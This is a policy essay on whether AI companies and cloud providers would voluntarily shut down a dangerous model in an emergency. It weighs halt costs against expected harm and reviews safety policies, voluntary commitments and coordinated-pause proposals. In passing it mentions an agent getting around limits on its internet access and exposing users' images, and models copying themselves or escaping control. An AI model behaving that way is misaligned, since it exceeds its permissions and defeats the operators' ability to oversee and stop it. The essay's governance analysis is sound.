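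Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI and supports the Kill Switch Act, told Roll Call that no law ensures that the companies building the most powerful models can turn them off when they malfunction or escape human control (*AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Before deciding who may order a shutdown, Congress could require companies to have that ability and test it regularly. California's recommendations would require developers of large AI systems to demonstrate that they can shut down their models in an emergency.

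## Would voluntary cooperation hold in an AI emergency that costs the firm?

If no official can order a shutdown in time, a developer that can switch off its model must decide whether to do so. That decision depends on how much the company expects to lose by shutting the model down and by leaving it running. Simple arithmetic shows when a company that considered only its own finances would shut it down, and how large a penalty would change its decision.

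### The company's choice as an inequality

A company halts voluntarily when

qL + S ≥ K

Here q is the company's own estimate of the chance that carrying on will cause serious harm, and L is the part of that harm that would fall on the company, through lawsuits, repairs and lost customers. S is the penalty it expects for refusing to halt, such as a fine, a government order or the resignation of key staff. K is the cost of halting. The public wants a halt when

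pH > K

where p is the best available estimate of the chance and H is the whole harm, whoever suffers it.

Suppose a developer has revenue of $50 billion a year, roughly the annualized figure The Wall Street Journal reported for OpenAI at the end of November 2026. The other figures in this example are illustrative. Withdrawing all its products for two days would cost the developer at most about $274 million in sales. The company thinks there is a 1 percent chance of a disaster that would cost it $5 billion, so it expects to lose $50 million by carrying on. The best available estimate is a 2 percent chance of $50 billion in total harm, an expected loss of $1 billion. The public would want the halt, but the company would save money by refusing unless S was at least $224 million.

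Anthropic's chief executive worries about disasters on that scale. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a lasting botnet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This was his personal judgment, and he published no calculation to support it.

Most of the gap in the example arises because the company would bear only $5 billion of the $50 billion harm. If the company accepted the 2 percent estimate, its expected loss would rise only to $100 million, and it would still carry on. If it kept its own 1 percent estimate but had to bear all $50 billion, its expected loss would be $500 million and it would halt without any penalty. With no penalty and only its $5 billion share at stake, the company would halt only if it put the chance of harm at about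 5.5 percent or more, while the public would want a halt at anything above 0.55 percent.

The length of the halt also matters. The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. At $50 billion a year, a halt that long would cost about $2.5 billion, and the company would stop voluntarily only if it saw at least a 49 percent chance of disaster. Officials are therefore more likely to get agreement to a short halt with a fixed review date.

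The inequality leaves out several things. A halt also hurts customers, such as a hospital that schedules operations with the model, so the public's cost is higher than K. The example assumes that halting prevents all the harm, which would be false if the model had already copied itself elsewhere. A company can also slow a model down or block one of its abilities instead of turning everything off. No company can pay out more than it is worth, so beyond a certain point a larger disaster adds nothing to L.

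People also do not always decide this way. Colonial Pipeline's supervisor had learned to stop first when he saw a hazard, and an engineer may stop a dangerous model because it is the right thing to do. The inequality is most useful for showing how much a company would have to rely on conscience when continuing would be better for it financially.

### Three decisions with different costs

The same calculation gives different results for a developer stopping a test, a developer withdrawing its main product, and a cloud provider cutting off a large customer. The figures below are illustrative, except for the revenue used to calculate the $274 million. The last column assumes the customer pays the provider $10 billion a year.

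| | Stop an internal test | Withdraw the main product | Cut off a large customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a two-day halt (K) | $1 million | $274 million | $55 million |
| Company's share of the harm (L) | $500 million | $5 billion | $500 million |
| Company's estimate of the chance (q) | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Expected loss from carrying on (qL) | $5 million | $50 million | $5 million |
| Penalty needed before it halts (S) | None | $224 million | $50 million |

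**Stopping an internal test.** A company should stop a suspicious test even if it cares only about money. OpenAI's staff let one continue before the Hugging Face intrusion, apparently because they underestimated the danger. The company has since adopted its 30-minute rule for serious alerts, but the monitoring behind the rule is expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the models being monitored.

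A company that stops one test for a day gives a rival almost no advantage, but pausing a whole training program can give the rival weeks. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again in September. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, linked that pause to a series of security incidents. In one, an agent got around limits on its internet access and used a public chatbot service, which exposed users' images.

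Anthropic also delayed the first major stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. These decisions are good evidence that developers will sometimes accept a delay while rivals keep working. But the companies chose when to pause and for how long, and they kept selling their existing products.

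Withdrawing the main product costs the developer much more, and the developer may not believe that the danger is real. The choice is harder still if a rival keeps running and takes customers. If 5 percent of the developer's revenue moved to a rival for a year, the halt would cost another $2.5 billion, and the penalty needed would rise from $224 million to about $2.7 billion. The public would lose much less, because those customers would still have an AI service and the rival would gain the revenue.

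The rival's model may be able to do the same damage. If criminals could switch to it within an hour, withdrawing the first model would prevent little harm, and both p and q should count only the harm that the halt would prevent. Anthropic made a similar argument in June, when it showed that other models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. The argument can be correct, but if every developer makes it about the others, none will halt. A simultaneous halt would avoid this problem and also keep customers from switching to a rival.

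**Cutting off a large customer.** A cloud provider has less reason to act because victims would probably sue the developer first. The provider may also know little about what its customer's model is doing. If the alarm was false, the customer could sue for breach of contract and take its $10 billion a year elsewhere. A provider that owns part of the customer, as Amazon does with Anthropic, could also lose money on its investment. A provider would act much faster if the model was attacking its own network, because L would be far larger.

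If one provider stops running a system, a rival can make that sacrifice useless by continuing to run it. Each provider would want to know that the others were acting too, but an agreement to refuse service could be an illegal boycott in ordinary times. Cooperation is therefore least reliable in this case, even though the penalty needed is smaller than for withdrawing a main product. A court order naming every provider would remove the uncertainty about whether the others would act.

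### What the companies' safety policies promise

Companies can make a halt more likely by publicly promising one in advance, because breaking the promise adds to the penalty for refusing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, defines two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches High until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches Critical also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

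OpenAI acted on the Critical rule in August 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the framework had committed the company to pausing development at the Critical level. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reported on August 7 that OpenAI could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its upcoming Astra model and was pausing some work. On August 18, many Astra training and evaluation runs were still on hold, while others continued under stricter security.

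OpenAI's delay of GPT-6 Astra is one of the best examples of a developer halting on uncertain evidence. But the delay was short, Astra was not yet earning money, and the company's own staff had raised the concern. OpenAI had already launched Astra by September 11, when *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) described the company's plans.

Anthropic makes a weaker promise about stopping alone. In the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company explains that it cannot commit to its full safety recommendations unless other developers follow them too. It instead makes promises that depend on its competitors, mostly for models that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research:

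| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | Delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the model is safe |
| All relevant competitors have strong safety measures | Delay as needed until it matches them |
| One competitor has a better safety measure that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

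The most obvious gap is a close race against a company with weak safeguards. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case, though it would "strongly consider" a pause. In April 2026, it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought it appropriate. A voluntary halt is therefore possible, but officials and rivals have little assurance that it would happen.

Both policies concentrate on decisions about training and releasing models, which companies usually make over weeks. Anthropic's policy contains little about how the company would respond if an official asked it to withdraw a model the same day. California's SB 53 gives such policies some legal force by requiring large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. But developers write these frameworks themselves and can change them if they publish the changes and explain why they made them. OpenAI (2026) said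 in May that its Preparedness Framework also includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

### How the promises changed

In April 2025 OpenAI adopted a policy that gave it more room to respond to competitors. It had previously promised not to release any model with more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that under the new policy it would release high-risk models with suitable safeguards, and might release a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said that before relaxing its requirements because of a rival, it would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger.

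Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards the next month. The standard already did not cover the most sophisticated spies working inside the company for a foreign state, and Anthropic now excluded a wider group of insiders. It explained that the dangers the standard addressed did not require protection against these insiders. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, was more critical of the company's record, writing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had changed some requirements "when inconvenient".

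The biggest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped an unconditional commitment from its policy. The earlier version had committed it to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic argued that if a careful company stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It added regular reports on its models' risks and a public list of safety goals, but described those goals as "not hard commitments". Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic had largely given up firm barriers to releasing models.

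Some changes added to the companies' promises. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports. In November it promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the field before using it in research to make future models more capable. OpenAI added its 30-minute rule in August and began rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

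These changes suggest the companies will add safety work they can do alone, but are reluctant to promise a pause that might put them behind competitors. A policy that a company can rewrite in a few months is also weak protection in an emergency its writers did not expect.

### How companies scored on their 2023 promises

AI companies' promises to the White House offer a broader test. Fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments in 2023, covering testing, security, information sharing and public reporting, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders test its models.

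Two researchers separately answered all 30 questions for each of the 16 companies. They agreed on about 76 percent of the answers and settled the others with their colleagues. They counted only information the companies had published by the end of 2024. A zero therefore means the team did not find enough public evidence, and a company may have kept some promises privately.

| Company | Score |
|---|---|
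| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average score was 53 percent. The six highest-scoring companies all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group. They averaged 74 percent, while the other companies averaged 41 percent. The group may have encouraged better practices, or companies that already cared about safety may have been more likely to join.

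Companies scored lowest on the commitment to protect their models' weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17 percent in its summary and 22.9 percent in its results. The company scores it describes fit only the lower figure. Some companies may not have described their security because doing so could help thieves.

Scores on individual questions are more useful than total scores for judging emergency cooperation. All 16 companies published what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared nonpublic safety information with the government, through agreements that let officials test their models. Only Google and Inflection got credit for giving their trust and safety teams enough authority or resources.

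None of the 30 questions concerned withdrawing a profitable product. Most of the promises cost little compared with a two-day shutdown, yet companies gave no public proof of keeping many of them. But some promises were worded too vaguely to test fairly. The four leading developers and cloud companies at the top of the table would also matter more in an AI emergency than most of those at the bottom.

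### Why cooperation might hold

Reputation is one reason to expect a company to halt. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says many people joined Anthropic because of a safety practice, and that rivals became interested in the practice when candidates told them this. He also says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead to follow its mission. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in September that maintaining public confidence justified the cost of giving more attention to safety, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

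Concern for reputation encourages a company to cooperate most when outsiders can see what it did. If it ignores a private warning and nothing goes wrong, outsiders may never know. Anthropic had a reputation for caution, but it did not withdraw Fable 5 before the government's letter arrived. Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes does not.

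Lawsuits can make the company bear more of the harm, and ignoring a clear warning would make it easier for victims to show that it was careless. In the example, the company would halt without any other penalty if it expected to bear about $27 billion of the $50 billion in harm. But victims would have to prove that the model caused their losses, and courts might take years. Amodei wants to keep existing liability law and add regulation because he does not think liability alone can ensure safety, and Mowshowitz agrees.

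Employees could pressure a company much sooner. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", and Fortune (2026) soon reported more than 1,200 signers. They included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In September, after resignations and public warnings from former researchers, Altman discussed a coordinated safety pause at a company meeting. Engineers have particular influence in an emergency because managers need them to keep a model running.

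According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the statement asked the government to help make a future slowdown possible, which is more modest than a call to stop. Employees also need to know about a danger before they can object to it. Since July, Anthropic has only had to share its complete risk reports with 200 or more employees, though other regular staff still get versions with few redactions.

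Fear of a government order may be the strongest reason to halt voluntarily. Suppose the developer in the example believes there is a 90 percent chance that officials will force it offline within six hours. If it refused to halt, it would keep about $34 million in sales from those six hours but would probably lose the rest of the two days' revenue anyway. The expected loss from the order is about $216 million, close to the $224 million penalty needed to persuade it to halt, so even a small additional risk to its reputation could be enough.

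This works only if officials know about the danger and can act quickly, but a company that fears an order may delay telling them. Legal doubts about the June directive could also lead another developer to fight an order in court. The $20 million daily fine in the proposed Kill Switch Act would add only $40 million over two days, so the threat of a shutdown would matter much more.

### Why cooperation might fail

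Early evidence of an AI emergency will often be ambiguous. A developer could sincerely put the chance of disaster at 0.1 percent while outside experts put it at 2 percent. In the example, the developer's estimate would cut the company's expected loss from $50 million to $5 million. The people judging the evidence would also know how much money a halt would cost, which could make them more skeptical than they realized.

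OpenAI's response to Astra shows that a company can stop before it is sure. Independent evaluators inside the company could also narrow the disagreement. Amodei has promised to give a team of evaluators access similar to that of employees, and Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reported that OpenAI would do the same. Such a team might recognize a danger within hours because it would not have to wait for the company to send records. But it could advise a halt only if someone told it about the problem, and the company would still decide whether to halt unless it had agreed otherwise.

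Competition may be harder to overcome. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the developers' position to the game theory problem in its title. Each company does better by continuing whatever the others do, although all might prefer that everyone slow down. The leading companies also disagree about who should decide. In June, Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a pause, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

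The dilemma is weaker in a two-day emergency than in a race lasting years. A rival gains little from two days of extra research and may have the same dangerous weakness. Developers have also become more willing to discuss joint action. In September, Altman hinted at a pact and told Oreskovic that the industry needed to put egos and competition aside (*OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, 2026). OpenAI proposed shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, but 凤凰网 noted that the company had not explained how anyone would enforce them.

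The simplest reason to doubt that voluntary cooperation would hold is the money at stake. Anthropic's shares began trading publicly in November 2026, so a voluntary shutdown could now cause an immediate fall in its share price as well as lost sales. Managers who expected a false alarm might wait for better evidence, especially if their largest customers threatened to leave.

Two days' sales are still only about half a percent of the year's revenue in the example. A developer could survive that loss, and a disaster might cost it far more. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets its directors consider the public interest alongside profit. This would give them some legal protection if shareholders complained about a costly halt, but it would not require them to halt.

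### What companies could settle beforehand

Researchers have suggested ways to make these decisions before an emergency. In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues sort loss of control by severity and duration, from a deviation that people can correct to a permanent loss. They recommend controlling where a company uses an AI system, which tools the system has and what it may do without approval. These controls could make halting cheaper for the company, because a developer that can take away a model's ability to run code on outside servers may not have to withdraw the chatbot that most customers use.

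Companies also need to practice halting at the right time. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) draws on engineering methods for finding hazards in complex systems. Analysts use one of them, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, to examine how a safety action could fail because someone never takes it, takes it too late or ends it too soon. With an AI system, ending a safety action too soon resembles the danger that Gruetzemacher described, in which dormant copies restart after responders relax their controls. Somani and colleagues at RAND found no clear threshold for starting an emergency response, so companies and officials would also have to agree on what should trigger a halt.

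A coordinated plan could reduce the advantage a rival gains by continuing to operate when another firm stops. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that a developer stop work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities and notify its competitors, which would then pause work on similar models. Work would resume after the developers had reduced the danger. The paper describes four versions: a voluntary pause backed by public pressure, an agreement among developers, a shared auditor, and a legal requirement. The later versions would give each company more assurance that its competitors would stop too.

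Antitrust law makes it risky for AI developers to agree to pause together. Lawfare explains that a company pausing by itself raises little concern, because the relevant law prohibits agreements between competitors. The risk of a joint pause depends on how firmly the developers commit to each other. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust action may deter companies from testing models together or sharing safety information, even when this would benefit the public. A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act could reduce that fear if officials approved it before an emergency.

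The government could also reduce the cost of a mistaken halt. If it promised to cover 80 percent of the lost sales in the example, the company's cost would fall from $274 million to $55 million, and a penalty of only $5 million would be enough. But paying a developer whose carelessness caused the danger would reward that carelessness. A fund that paid only for false alarms would partly avoid this problem, if independent investigators decided which alarms were false.
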